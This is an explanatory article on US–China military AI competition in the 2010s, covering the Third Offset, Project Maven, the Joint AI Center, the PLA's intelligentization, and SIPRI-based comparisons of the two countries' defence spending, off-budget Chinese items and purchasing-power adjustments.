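# US–China military AI competition in the 2010s: defence budgets, AI spending estimates and the arms race debate

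## The two militaries and their interest in AI, 2010 to 2019

The United States and China had the two largest defence budgets in the world in the 2010s. China's military spending rose quickly, while American spending fell and then partly recovered. Both countries' armed forces began to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) during the decade, and by its end American officials and journalists were speaking of a new arms race. Some compared the situation to 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and shocked the United States into a large national effort in science and technology. Whether those comparisons hold depends partly on how much each country spent, and partly on what each military wanted AI for and how far it had got by 2019.

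### What "AI" meant to defence planners

Defence planners had no agreed definition of AI. The US Congress told the secretary of defense to produce one by August 2019, but the government still had none three months after that deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Meanwhile, the Pentagon used a loose description from the public summary of its first AI strategy, which called AI "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", such as recognising patterns or making predictions (Department of Defense, 2018). *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) points out that this description also covers autopilots and signal processing systems that the military has owned for decades.

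Planners were excited by a newer method, machine learning, in which software works out its own procedures from a large set of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Interest in it took off around 2010, when large data sets, better learning techniques and faster processors all became available. Every AI system of the decade was narrow, meaning it was good at a single kind of problem.

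Most military uses of AI were unglamorous. Drones recorded far more video than human analysts could watch, so both militaries wanted software that could find vehicles and people in the footage. In logistics, software trained on maintenance records could predict which helicopter part was likely to fail next. In headquarters, planners hoped for decision-support software, which combines reports from many sources and suggests options to a commander.

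Autonomy, the ability of a system to choose among actions without step-by-step human control, overlaps with AI but is distinct from it. A drone can hold its course using fixed rules, without machine learning, and image-recognition software can sort photographs without steering anything. The Congressional Research Service noted that writers on the subject used the terms interchangeably and that their definitions often conflicted. Fedasiuk and colleagues found the same problem in Chinese sources, where defence engineers frequently conflate the words for "unmanned" and "autonomous".

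This vagueness makes the two countries harder to compare, and AI is hard to count even when people agree on what it is. Analysts can count missiles or submarines in satellite photographs, but AI is a component of something else and is usually invisible. The Congressional Research Service warned that buying it would mostly not produce "countable objects". Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran an early Pentagon AI project, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition". The same image-recognition method can pick out cats in online videos or fighters in drone footage over Syria. Commercial firms did most of the development, so a country's military potential in AI depended on companies, researchers and chips that do not appear in any defence budget.

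### The American side: from the Third Offset to the Joint AI Center

The American effort grew out of worries about both technology and budgets. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative that he expected to become a third "offset" strategy. In *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* (Hagel, 2014), he argued that while the United States had spent more than a decade on "grinding stability operations", Russia and China had been buying submarines, advanced aircraft and more accurate long-range missiles to blunt its technological edge. With resources shrinking, he doubted the Pentagon could respond by enlarging the force or "simply outspending potential adversaries on current systems".

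An offset is a way of cancelling an opponent's advantage without matching it in kind. Hagel put his deputy, Robert Work, in charge of the initiative. Work explained the idea with two Cold War examples in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in April 2016. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies had far more troops and tanks in Europe than the West did. The United States made up for this with battlefield nuclear weapons, the first offset. Once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, the threat to use them was no longer believable, and from 1975 the Pentagon pursued a second offset built on guided munitions, new sensors and stealth aircraft.

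The third offset was to rest on AI and autonomy, though Hagel's 2014 list of priority technologies did not name AI. It included robotics, autonomous systems, big data and 3D printing. By 2016 Work was calling AI and autonomy the "technological sauce" of the whole strategy. He wanted to place them inside what he called battle networks, and his example was British air defence in the Second World War. Radar and lookouts detected the bombers, underground command posts assembled the reports and gave orders, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns carried them out. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation* lists the five areas he singled out: learning machines, collaboration between people and machines, aids to the individual soldier such as exoskeletons, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and better autonomous weapons. Work insisted that humans would keep the decision to use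 lethal force, but he allowed that, against a salvo of sixty missiles, a machine would have to sort out the targets as programmed.

Work openly acknowledged a weakness in the plan. Government laboratories had produced stealth and precision weapons, and for some years the Soviet Union had no easy way to obtain them. The technology behind the third offset, however, came from commercial firms and a worldwide research base, so any competitor could obtain it and become what Work called a "fast follower". The United States could keep its advantage only by continuing to develop the technology, which may be why the strategy sounded like a race from the start.

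Project Maven was the first attempt to put the idea into practice quickly. On 26 April 2017 Work signed the memorandum that created it, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and had to move much faster to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He gave the team the comparatively modest task of fielding software to help analysts process drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), and fitting new algorithms into existing systems in 90-day sprints.

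According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six members and its software was soon in use against ISIS, whereas conventional defence programmes take years or decades to reach the field. Much of the work was cleaning and labelling video, which analysts had to do before any algorithm could learn from it. The team began with 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He told the Department of Defense's reporter that commercial partners were indispensable, and described an "AI arms race" among the large internet companies.

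In January 2018, the Department of Defense made long-term competition with China and Russia its principal priority. Its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) declared that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" was now the main concern of US national security. The summary lists AI with autonomy, robotics, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology among the technologies that would decide whether the United States could win future wars. It also repeats, in harder terms, Work's warning that because much of the new technology would come from the commercial sector, rivals would have it too, and the lead the country had "grown accustomed" to could erode.

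Five months later, a Pentagon memorandum of 27 June 2018, reported in GovAI's *JAIC*, established a permanent office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Its purpose was to speed up the delivery of AI tools and coordinate the department's many separate projects. Its director was Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who had directed Maven. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Shanahan (2019) described the centre as a start-up inside the Department of Defense. It would coordinate all AI projects costing more than $15 million a year but would not control their money or execution. Longer-term research stayed with bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

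The centre's first missions were to extend Maven's image analysis, predict maintenance problems in H-60 helicopters, help respond to wildfires and hurricanes, and detect intruders in military computer networks. Shanahan chose them because the data existed and results would come early. The centre was still defining the problem for a project aimed at "peer and near-peer competitors", in effect China and Russia, with work due in fiscal year 2020. American officials gave great-power competition as their reason for adopting AI, but they first used it largely for other purposes.

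### The Chinese side: three stages of modernisation

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, fitted AI into a scheme of modernisation that it already had. Fedasiuk and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, describe three stages:

- **Mechanization**, a priority from the 1980s, meant giving units modern vehicles and platforms, such as armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles, mainly for troops along China's land borders.
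- **Informatization**, dominant from the 1990s, meant linking forces through information networks and fighting with long-range precision weapons, on the theory that the side with better information wins.
- **Intelligentization**, which entered the defence white papers in 2015, means building AI and autonomous systems on top of the other two, so that machines take over part of the fighting from people.

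American wars strongly influenced this sequence. NIDS, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the PLA's interest in high-technology weapons to its study of the US Army in the Gulf War. That study led to a doctrine of "local wars under high-tech conditions", which the PLA recast around information systems under Hu Jintao, China's leader in the 2000s. Chinese strategists also closely followed the Pentagon's Third Offset. PLA leaders regard the United States as a "strong enemy" and also, Fedasiuk and colleagues found, as a role model for developing AI.

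The CSET team traced the change of emphasis by counting how often the words for the three stages occur in the nine defence white papers that China published between 2000 and 2019. References to mechanization and informatization became much less prominent after 2013, and intelligentization began to appear in the papers of 2015 and 2019. The count is useful evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted to stress in public but weaker evidence about the forces themselves, because a word can fade from official documents long before the work it stands for is finished. The count is also not adjusted for the length of each paper. The idea of intelligent warfare is a little older than the term, since a PLA strategy text of 2013 mentions "intelligent weaponry" without using the word intelligentization.

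The stages also overlapped. Dean Cheng, an analyst whom Fedasiuk and colleagues quote, observed that some PLA units were flying drones and sharing targeting data over networks while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns.

Some senior officers nonetheless saw AI as a chance to skip ahead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, expected AI to bring a "profound military revolution". The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("Digitization") quotes his 2017 warning: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

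That same summer, on 20 July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to take the global lead in AI by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry and research, though American commentary often treats it as a military document. It covers the military in a section on military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military technology. The plan calls for regular coordination among research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, with results passing between the civilian and military sides.

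Military-civil fusion responds to the problem that Work described in Brussels, because the civilian sector leads in AI in China too. China's traditional arms industry was state-owned, inefficient and cut off from the rest of the economy. Fusion and a reorganisation of military procurement gave the PLA better access to the work of companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. This seems to have had some effect. In PLA purchasing records from 2020, Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. They also noted that other scholars doubted whether the arms industry could adapt.

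The Pentagon wanted much the same relationship with American firms, but it had to win them over with contracts. The Congressional Research Service reported that some AI companies were unwilling to work with it on ethical grounds. Chinese firms had less room to refuse because the law required them to cooperate with the authorities on national security. This difference is easy to exaggerate, since China's policy was partly an attempt to bring its closed arms sector closer to the level of civilian involvement that the United States already had.

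### How the PLA judged itself

Chinese assessments of the PLA in this period were often gloomy. The fullest official statement is the defence white paper of July 2019, the PRC State Council's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The government conceded there that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needed to improve its informatization, in a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019). By its own account, China's military was still working on these first two stages when foreign analysts began to write about the third, intelligentization. The white paper places intelligentized warfare "on the horizon", in the translation given by the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. The PLA did not announce that it had "basically achieved" mechanization until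 2020.

Chinese writers were also pessimistic about AI in particular, and generally placed the PLA behind the US military. A 2018 assessment found that the PLA lacked AI tools to process the mass of material its surveillance systems were already collecting, the same problem that Project Maven had begun to tackle a year earlier. Others, including China's leader Xi Jinping, thought the PLA lacked the organisation and trained people it needed to fight as a single networked force. Some worried that American advances in AI would let US forces overwhelm Chinese air defences or strike command posts before anyone could react.

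These admissions deserve some weight, since a government gains little prestige by publishing them. But an armed service that calls itself backward is also making a case for money, and The Diplomat suggests that Chinese complaints about American innovation "in pursuit of absolute military superiority" may have served that purpose. Hagel's and Work's warnings about a vanishing American edge call for the same caution. Both sets of statements can be true, because the American lead could shrink while China remained well behind.

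### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the Defense Innovation Initiative and a third offset strategy |
| 2015 | China's defence white paper refers to intelligentization for the first time |
| April 2016 | Work, in Brussels, names AI and autonomy as the core of the third offset |
| 26 April 2017 | Work establishes Project Maven |
| 20 July 2017 | China's State Council releases its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
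| 19 January 2018 | The Pentagon publishes the summary of the National Defense Strategy |
| 27 June 2018 | The Pentagon establishes the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| February 2019 | The Pentagon releases the public summary of its first AI strategy |
| 24 July 2019 | China publishes the white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* |

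## How the ratio of US to Chinese military spending changed

The United States spent six to seven times as much on its military as China did in 2010, and about three times as much by 2019. In dollar terms, most of this change came before 2015, a period when few officials in either country were talking about AI. The figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose annually updated series on military expenditure is the most widely used.

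SIPRI tries to count all state spending for military purposes, including items outside the defence ministry's budget. *Global developments in military expenditure, 2019*, a chapter by Tian, Wezeman and colleagues in SIPRI's yearbook, puts the Department of Defense at 89% of the American total. The rest was nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy, military aid from the State Department, and the military share of the intelligence budget. SIPRI added the intelligence item only in 2020, which raised the 2019 total by 6.6%, so American figures in older articles tend to be lower. SIPRI counts outlays, the money the government spends in a year. Congress grants budget authority, which the Pentagon may spend over several years, so the two totals rarely match. For China, SIPRI starts from the official defence budget and adds estimates of what that budget omits.

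### Ratio, gap and share of GDP

The spending ratio is US military expenditure divided by China's in the same year, and the spending gap is US expenditure minus China's. The gap can widen while the ratio stays almost the same, because the United States started from a much larger total. In 2019 American spending grew by 5.3% after inflation and Chinese spending by 5.1%, so the ratio hardly changed. But American spending rose by $36.2 billion and Chinese spending by $13.0 billion, so the gap widened by about $23 billion.

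The military burden is SIPRI's term for military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). A country whose economy doubles can double its military spending without raising this share. The ratio of US to Chinese military spending equals the ratio of the two countries' military burdens multiplied by the ratio of their GDPs. This formula separates the effect of changes in military burden from the effect of changes in GDP.

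Tian, Lopes da Silva and Marksteiner warn in *Global developments in military expenditure, 2020* that SIPRI's figures are better for tracking one country over time than for comparing two countries. SIPRI cannot apply its definition identically everywhere, so it prioritises using the same definition for each country from year to year. If the Chinese estimate is too low by a similar percentage every year, the ratio of US to Chinese spending is too high in every year, but the percentage fall in the ratio is still right.

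### The figures year by year

The table uses SIPRI's estimates of Chinese spending as revised in January 2021, which are about 8% lower than its earlier ones. Macrotrends' *China Military Spending/Defense Budget 1989-2025* and IndexMundi's *China* both reproduce this series. The shares of GDP come from HistorySaid's *United States Military Spending 2010s* and *China Military Spending 2010s*, which copy them from the World Bank. The US dollar figures from 2015 onward are SIPRI's totals from its 2020 and 2021 yearbooks. Those for 2010 to 2014 are the share of GDP multiplied by US GDP, and should be accurate to within one or two billion dollars.

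SIPRI (2026) has since replaced all its earlier data with an April 2026 edition. In the new fact sheet, military spending in 2016 was 3.4% of GDP for the United States and 1.7% for China, both within 0.1 percentage points of the figures in the table.

| Year | US ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio | Gap ($bn, rounded) | US share of GDP | China's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 737 | 105.5 | 7.0 | 630 | 4.90% | 1.73% |
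| 2011 | 752 | 125.3 | 6.0 | 630 | 4.82% | 1.66% |
| 2012 | 725 | 145.1 | 5.0 | 580 | 4.46% | 1.70% |
| 2013 | 679 | 164.1 | 4.1 | 510 | 4.02% | 1.71% |
| 2014 | 648 | 182.1 | 3.6 | 470 | 3.68% | 1.74% |
| 2015 | 634 | 196.5 | 3.2 | 440 | 3.46% | 1.78% |
| 2016 | 640 | 198.5 | 3.2 | 440 | 3.40% | 1.77% |
| 2017 | 647 | 210.4 | 3.1 | 440 | 3.30% | 1.71% |
| 2018 | 682 | 232.5 | 2.9 | 450 | 3.30% | 1.67% |
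| 2019 | 734 | 240.3 | 3.1 | 490 | 3.41% | 1.68% |

*Dollar figures are at the prices and exchange rates of each year.*

The ratio of US to Chinese military spending fell by almost half in four years, from 7.0 in 2010 to 3.6 in 2014. It then fell more slowly to 2.9 in 2018 and rose slightly in 2019. The steep decline ended before the Pentagon made competition with China and Russia its first priority in January 2018.

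Exchange rates make the slowdown look sharper than it was. *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) shows Chinese spending growing by 8% in 2016, from 1,224 billion to 1,320 billion yuan. In dollars it grew by only 1%, because the yuan lost value that year. The yuan fell again in 2019, so an 8% rise in yuan was only a 3% rise in dollars, which is why the ratio rose slightly. From 2015 to 2019, Chinese spending rose by 36% in yuan and 22% in dollars. China was still gaining on the United States in the second half of the decade, though more slowly than in the first.

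### How much of the change came from each side

A calculation at constant prices, which are adjusted for inflation, avoids much of this trouble. SIPRI's fact sheet *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2019* (Tian, Kuimova and colleagues, April 2020) put American spending in 2019 at $732 billion, 15% less in real terms than in 2010, and Chinese spending at an estimated $261 billion, 85% more than in 2010. Dividing $732 billion by 0.85 and $261 billion by 1.85 gives the 2010 levels in 2019 prices.

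| | 2010, in 2019 dollars | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $861bn | $732bn | −$129bn |
| China | $141bn | $261bn | +$120bn |
| Ratio | 6.1 | 2.8 | −54% |
| Gap | $720bn | $471bn | −35% |

These ratios are lower than those in the yearly table mainly because the April 2020 fact sheet predates the downward revision of the Chinese series. The old estimate for China in 2010 was $115.7 billion, which would give a ratio of 6.4 at 2010 prices instead of 7.0. Faster inflation in China explains the rest of the difference for 2010. The revision lowered the estimate for every year of the decade by 8% or 9%, so it raised the ratio throughout but had much less effect on how far the ratio fell.

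Growth in Chinese spending accounts for 79% of the fall in the ratio of US to Chinese military spending, and American cuts account for 21%. The cuts multiplied the ratio by 0.85, and Chinese growth divided it by 1.85. Because these effects multiply, the shares are based on their logarithms, which add. Chinese growth contributes 0.615 and the American cuts 0.163, for a total of 0.778. If American spending had stayed at its 2010 level, Chinese growth would have reduced the ratio from 6.1 to 3.3. The American cuts alone would have reduced it to 5.2.

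The dollar gap between US and Chinese military spending narrowed by $249 billion, of which $129 billion came from lower American spending and $120 billion from higher Chinese spending. American spending fell by 15% while Chinese spending rose by 85%, but the American cut was slightly larger in dollars because the American budget started out much larger. China's increase therefore explains most of the change in the ratio but only about half of the change in the gap.

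Shares of GDP give another breakdown of the change. In the yearly table, the share of GDP that the United States spent on its military was 2.8 times China's in 2010 and 2.0 times in 2019. The American economy, measured in dollars, was about 2.5 times the size of China's in 2010 and 1.5 times in 2019. By this measure, about three fifths of the fall in the ratio came from the faster growth of China's economy, and about two fifths from the decline in the share of American GDP spent on the military. The American contribution is larger in this breakdown because the baseline assumes that the United States kept spending 4.9% of a growing GDP. American spending in 2019 would then have been about $1,055 billion and the ratio 4.4.

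### Why Chinese spending grew

China's military spending grew because its economy grew. In the April 2020 figures, the military share of Chinese GDP was 1.9% in both 2010 and 2019. In the revised series, it stayed between 1.66% and 1.78%. By 2019 spending had risen for 25 years in a row, the longest run of increases for any country in the database, and was ten times its 1994 level.

Keeping military spending at a steady share of GDP was still a political choice. China's government could have let it lag behind the economy, as India's did over the same decade. Tian and colleagues show that India's share fell from 2.7% to 2.4% of GDP even though its spending rose by 37%. Chinese leaders also had long-term plans for the money. The 2019 defence white paper set targets of fully modernising the armed forces by 2035 and making them "world-class" by the middle of the century. It also referred to narrowing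 the gap with the world's leading militaries, which Tian and colleagues take to mean the United States.

The figures show no sign that China strained its economy to catch up in the 2010s. It could have spent much more. If China had spent 3.41% of its GDP on its military in 2019, as the United States did, its spending would have been about $490 billion, and the ratio of US to Chinese spending would have been 1.5.

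### Why American spending fell and then recovered

The US military build-up that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 peaked in 2010. SIPRI found that US spending in 2014, after four years of cuts, was still 45% higher than in 2001. A comparison that starts in 2010 therefore makes the later US decline look steeper than a comparison over twenty years would.

The first reason for the decline was the withdrawal of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan. US military spending fell by an average of 5.1% a year between 2011 and 2014, as troops left. By 2015 most of them had left Afghanistan, and over the next three years spending fell by an average of 1.2% a year. In all, it fell by 22% in real terms between 2010 and 2017.

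Congress was also trying to reduce the federal deficit. The Budget Control Act of 2011 limited federal spending and backed the limits with automatic cuts, known as sequestration. SIPRI (2012) described these as across-the-board cuts that would begin in January 2013 and total $1.2 trillion. SIPRI later attributed the 6.5% fall in US military spending in 2014, the year Hagel complained of shrinking resources, to deficit reduction.

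The effects of the Act and the withdrawals are hard to separate because they overlapped. The Act's limits did not apply to the budget for "overseas contingency operations", which was meant for wars, and Congress regularly put extra money there. In 2019 this category still held $69 billion, almost a tenth of all US military spending. Tian and colleagues note that the automatic cuts were last used in the early 2010s. The steep declines also ended when the troops came home, while the limits were still law. This suggests that the Act mattered most in its first years and that the end of the large deployments explains more of the decade's fall.

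Spending on patrols, fuel and supply convoys in Afghanistan did little to prepare the United States for a war in the western Pacific. Cutting it lowered the ratio of US to Chinese military spending without necessarily weakening the forces that China's military worried about. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel drew a similar contrast in 2014.

US military spending began to rise again after 2017. The Obama administration had prepared for the increases, but they came under Donald Trump, who had campaigned on rebuilding what he called a "depleted" military. Within months of taking office he added $15 billion to the 2017 defence budget. Tian and colleagues report that total US military spending grew in real terms by 3.0% in 2018 and 5.7% in 2019. Their 2019 figure is slightly higher than the one in the April 2020 fact sheet. Some of the money paid for 16,000 more military personnel and for new conventional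 and nuclear weapons. The budget for research, development, test and evaluation, which funds most AI projects, rose from $68 billion in 2017 to $89 billion in 2019. That was an increase of 31% before adjusting for inflation, compared with 15% for the Department of Defense's total budget. In July 2019 Congress raised the spending limits.

### Testing the claim that China was catching up

China's military spending rose from about a sixth of the US level to more than a third at constant prices. It grew much faster than that of any other large military power.

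The gap between US and Chinese military spending narrowed by about a third over the decade but had begun to widen again by the end, so it supports the claim only for part of the period. The SIPRI yearbook published in 2020 reported that the gap grew in 2019 for the first time since 2003. A year later, SIPRI revised its figures and concluded that the gap had started widening in 2018. In 2019 the gap was $471 billion, still 1.8 times China's total military spending.

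China's military spending was flat as a share of GDP, and in 2019 the United States still spent twice as large a share of its GDP on the military. The gap between the two shares narrowed from about 3.2 percentage points to 1.7, but only because the American share fell.

Annual spending is also a poor measure of a military's strength at a given time, because ships and aircraft last for decades and SIPRI's figures do not measure the weapons, training and knowledge that earlier budgets paid for. Over the ten years in the table, the United States spent about $6.9 trillion and China about $1.8 trillion, a ratio of 3.8. Much of the American money went on wages, fuel and two wars, so these totals overstate what it added to the country's lasting strength. Still, even from 2015 to 2017, when the gap was narrowest, the United States spent about $440 billion a year more than China and was adding to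 a larger existing force.

China's position looks stronger in its own region. By 2019 it accounted for 50% of military spending in Asia and Oceania, up from 36% in 2010. It spent nearly four times as much as India and more than five times as much as Japan, whose spending grew by only 2% over the decade. The United States has to divide its forces between several regions, so its roughly three-to-one lead in worldwide spending does not give it a three-to-one advantage near Taiwan. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices also shrinks the American lead, though the Watson Institute's *Reality Check* still found a substantial one in 2022.

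Claims that China was catching up were often forecasts, and forecasts from these numbers depend heavily on the years chosen. Between 2010 and 2019, the ratio in constant prices fell by about 8% a year. If that had continued, the two countries would have spent the same amount in about 2031, but at their 2019 growth rates, China would never have caught up.

### Where the ratio stands now

SIPRI puts military spending in 2025 at $954 billion for the United States and an estimated $336 billion for China. The ratio was 2.8, compared with 3.2 in 2024 and 3.1 in the revised figures for 2019. It fell in 2025 mainly because there was no new American military aid for Ukraine, and Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on military spending, told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that the fall in US spending was likely to be short-lived. The dollar ratio has changed little since 2019, but inflation accounts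 for most of the growth in US spending. In real terms, US spending rose by 11% between 2016 and 2025, and China's rose by 62%.

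## What China's total includes and what its money buys

Analysts have published at least four totals for China's military spending in 2019, and the highest is one and a half times the lowest. They differ because some include more costs beyond the official defence budget than others. Soldiers, food and building work also cost less in China than in the United States. Adjusting for these price differences can change the ratio between the two countries' spending about as much as the choice among the four totals does.

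### Four totals for 2019

Tian and Su set out the competing figures when they revised SIPRI's estimate in January 2021. Each ratio below is SIPRI's April 2020 figure for the United States, $732 billion, divided by one of the Chinese totals.

| Chinese total for 2019 | Amount | US spending divided by China's |
|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | $175bn | 4.2 |
| Pentagon estimate | about $200bn | 3.7 |
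| SIPRI, revised estimate | $240bn | 3.1 |
| SIPRI, earlier estimate | $261bn | 2.8 |

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, put China's 2018 total at $225 billion, close to SIPRI's revised figure of $233 billion.

The ratio of 4.2 is misleading because it compares a broad American total with a narrow Chinese one. The Department of Defense accounted for about $650 billion of the $732 billion American total. Dividing the $650 billion by China's official budget gives a ratio of 3.7.

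China's government announces its defence budget as a single number. It also sends the United Nations a short breakdown into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, though not every year. Bartels (2022), in *Persistent Knowledge Gaps in the Chinese Defense Budget*, calls these reports a half-filled version of the UN's simplified form, with nothing entered for research and development (R&D). According to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, the official budget omits parts of the space programme, recruitment bonuses for college students and the running costs of provincial bases.

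China's official defence budget is probably more complete than it used to be. According to CSIS, the Pentagon thought in 2002 that real spending might be four times the announced budget, but by 2025 it estimated that spending was 32 to 63% above it. Independent estimates have also moved closer together. IISS's total for 2025 is $341 billion, which is within 2% of SIPRI's, while the official budget is about $246.5 billion.

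### SIPRI's revision, item by item

SIPRI's earlier method came from Shaoguang Wang, who in 1999 identified seven kinds of military spending outside the official budget. Wang's evidence dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and some of it was out of date by 2019. The table gives the old and new estimates for 2019 from Tian and Su.

| Billion yuan, 2019 | Old | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,213 | 1,213 | 0 |
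| People's Armed Police | 224.6 | 123.6 | −101.0 |
| Military R&D outside the budget | 173.9 | 172.6 | −1.3 |
| Payments to demobilised and retired soldiers | 112.1 | 139.9 | +27.8 |
| Military construction | 69.4 | 0.1 | −69.3 |
| Arms imports | 10.0 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| Coast guard | 0 | 11.1 | +11.1 |
| Total | 1,803 | 1,660 | −142 |

*Totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.*

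The largest cut in SIPRI's estimate is to spending on the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that keeps order at home and supports the PLA in wartime. The force included firefighting, forestry, gold mining and hydropower units until a 2017 reform moved them to civilian authorities. Its budget fell by 40% between 2018 and 2019, which showed how much of the earlier money had paid for civilian work. For 1989 to 2018, SIPRI now counts 75% of the central government's spending on the force and 15% of local governments', and it derived both percentages from that single year's fall.

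The estimate of China's military construction spending in 2019 fell from 69 billion yuan to 96 million after Tian and Su found budget documents that listed military-related construction separately. The older method relied on Wang's assumption that military projects took 5% of state construction spending, a share drawn from the years 1949 to 1979. When the government stopped publishing the necessary data after 2006, SIPRI raised its estimate each year in line with economic growth.

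The new construction figure is probably too low, since it may miss China's building of military facilities on islands in the South China Sea. Tian and Su found no reliable cost for that work. One online article put the expansion of Fiery Cross Reef alone at 30 billion yuan but did not explain how it reached that number. Tian and Su think SIPRI's figure could be short by a few hundred million to a few billion yuan. Even a shortfall of five billion yuan would be only 0.3% of the total.

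SIPRI is also phasing out arms imports as a separate item. Wang had a good reason to add them in the 1990s, because China signed contracts with Russia worth about $2 billion in 1991 and 1992, when its equipment budget was roughly $3.6 billion a year. By 2019 that budget was at least $60 billion and China made nearly all its own weapons. Tian and Su also noted that most later writers who placed imports outside the budget either cited Wang or simply assumed this was so.

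The estimate had already stopped including the PLA's business earnings in 2018. The PLA had long rented out barracks, treated civilians in its hospitals and sold farm produce, partly to cover soldiers' living expenses. In 2015 Xi Jinping ordered it to stop within three years. Some of this trade probably survives, but outsiders cannot measure it. Nor can they measure subsidies to arms companies, which SIPRI has counted as zero since 2010. China Electronics Technology Group, a large state-owned arms maker, received 3.3 billion yuan in subsidies in 2019, but its accounts do not separate military from civilian support.

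SIPRI added the coast guard because it had come to resemble a military force. China formed it in 2013 from five civilian agencies and put it under the armed police in 2018. Its largest ships carry 76-millimetre guns, while the biggest American cutters carry 57-millimetre guns. SIPRI estimates the coast guard's budget and counts half of it as military. For years after 2015, SIPRI scales the estimate by the number of ships. This method is rough, but the coast guard makes up only 0.7% of the total.

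Payments to former soldiers were the only existing item to rise. SIPRI treats ordinary pensions as part of the cost of keeping an army, and it now includes living allowances for some veterans. It still leaves out compensation for wartime injuries, which it regards as a cost of past military activity.

### Why R&D is the weakest number

Military R&D outside the official budget is the largest and least certain item that SIPRI adds. SIPRI estimates this at about $25 billion in 2019, a tenth of its total for that year. It starts from the central government's science and technology budget and subtracts what civilian agencies say they spent. It attributes the remainder to agencies with military or security functions and assumes that 90% of it is military. The disclosures it uses cover only 2011 to 2014. SIPRI scales its 2011 estimate with the science budget, so a later shift towards or away from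 military research would not appear in the series.

China's government says the equipment part of its defence budget already covers R&D. If so, SIPRI counts some money twice. Few outside analysts accept the official account. Bartels quotes the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung, who argues that most defence research money comes from elsewhere in the central budget, especially from the state agency that oversees the defence industry.

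In *China Defense Spending Estimate Method*, the appendix to their own estimate, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) added up spending by defence-related industries and national research programmes. Their total was 15% of the official budget, close to SIPRI's figure of about 14%. Because they also checked their figure against SIPRI's, the match is weaker support than a fully independent estimate would be.

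The uncertainty changes the overall ratio only modestly. If 50% of the unexplained science money were military, instead of 90%, China's 2019 total would drop to about $229 billion and the ratio would be 3.2. If off-budget R&D were double SIPRI's estimate, the total would be about $265 billion and the ratio 2.8. The uncertainty matters much more for estimates of spending on a research-heavy technology such as AI.

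### What a yuan buys

According to *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024), a US Army sergeant with no more than two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month, and a Chinese soldier of equivalent rank earns about 7,300 yuan. At the market rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, a million yuan is worth about $139,000, enough to pay the American sergeant for 51 months. In China, the same million yuan pays a sergeant for 137 months. The two salaries would be equal at an exchange rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar.

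Purchasing power parity (PPP) applies this reasoning to a whole basket of goods. The World Bank publishes PPP rates based on price surveys in many countries. In 2017 its general rate for China was 4.2 yuan to the dollar, while the market rate was about 6.8. A yuan therefore bought, on average, 1.6 times as much as the market rate implied.

That average includes housing, restaurant meals and other things whose prices depend on local wages. Advanced weapons depend more on aircraft engines, computer chips and precision machine tools, which trade at world prices or cost a great deal to develop at home. In the same survey, the World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3 yuan to the dollar. A machine that cost $1 million in the United States would have cost about $1.4 million in China at the market exchange rate. Applying the general rate to fighter aircraft may therefore overstate how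 much China's money buys.

The last column of the table converts China's official 2017 budget using a separate rate for each kind of spending, following the method of Fravel and colleagues. Their personnel rate of 3.4 combines military pay with consumer prices. For training and maintenance, they average the general, consumer and market rates, which gives 5.0 at the 2017 market rate. For equipment, they use the World Bank's machinery rate.

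| 2017 official budget | Billion yuan | Market rate | General PPP | Separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 321 | $47bn | $77bn | $95bn |
| Training and maintenance | 293 | $43bn | $70bn | $59bn |
| Equipment | 429 | $63bn | $103bn | $46bn |
| Total | 1,043 | $153bn | $250bn | $200bn |

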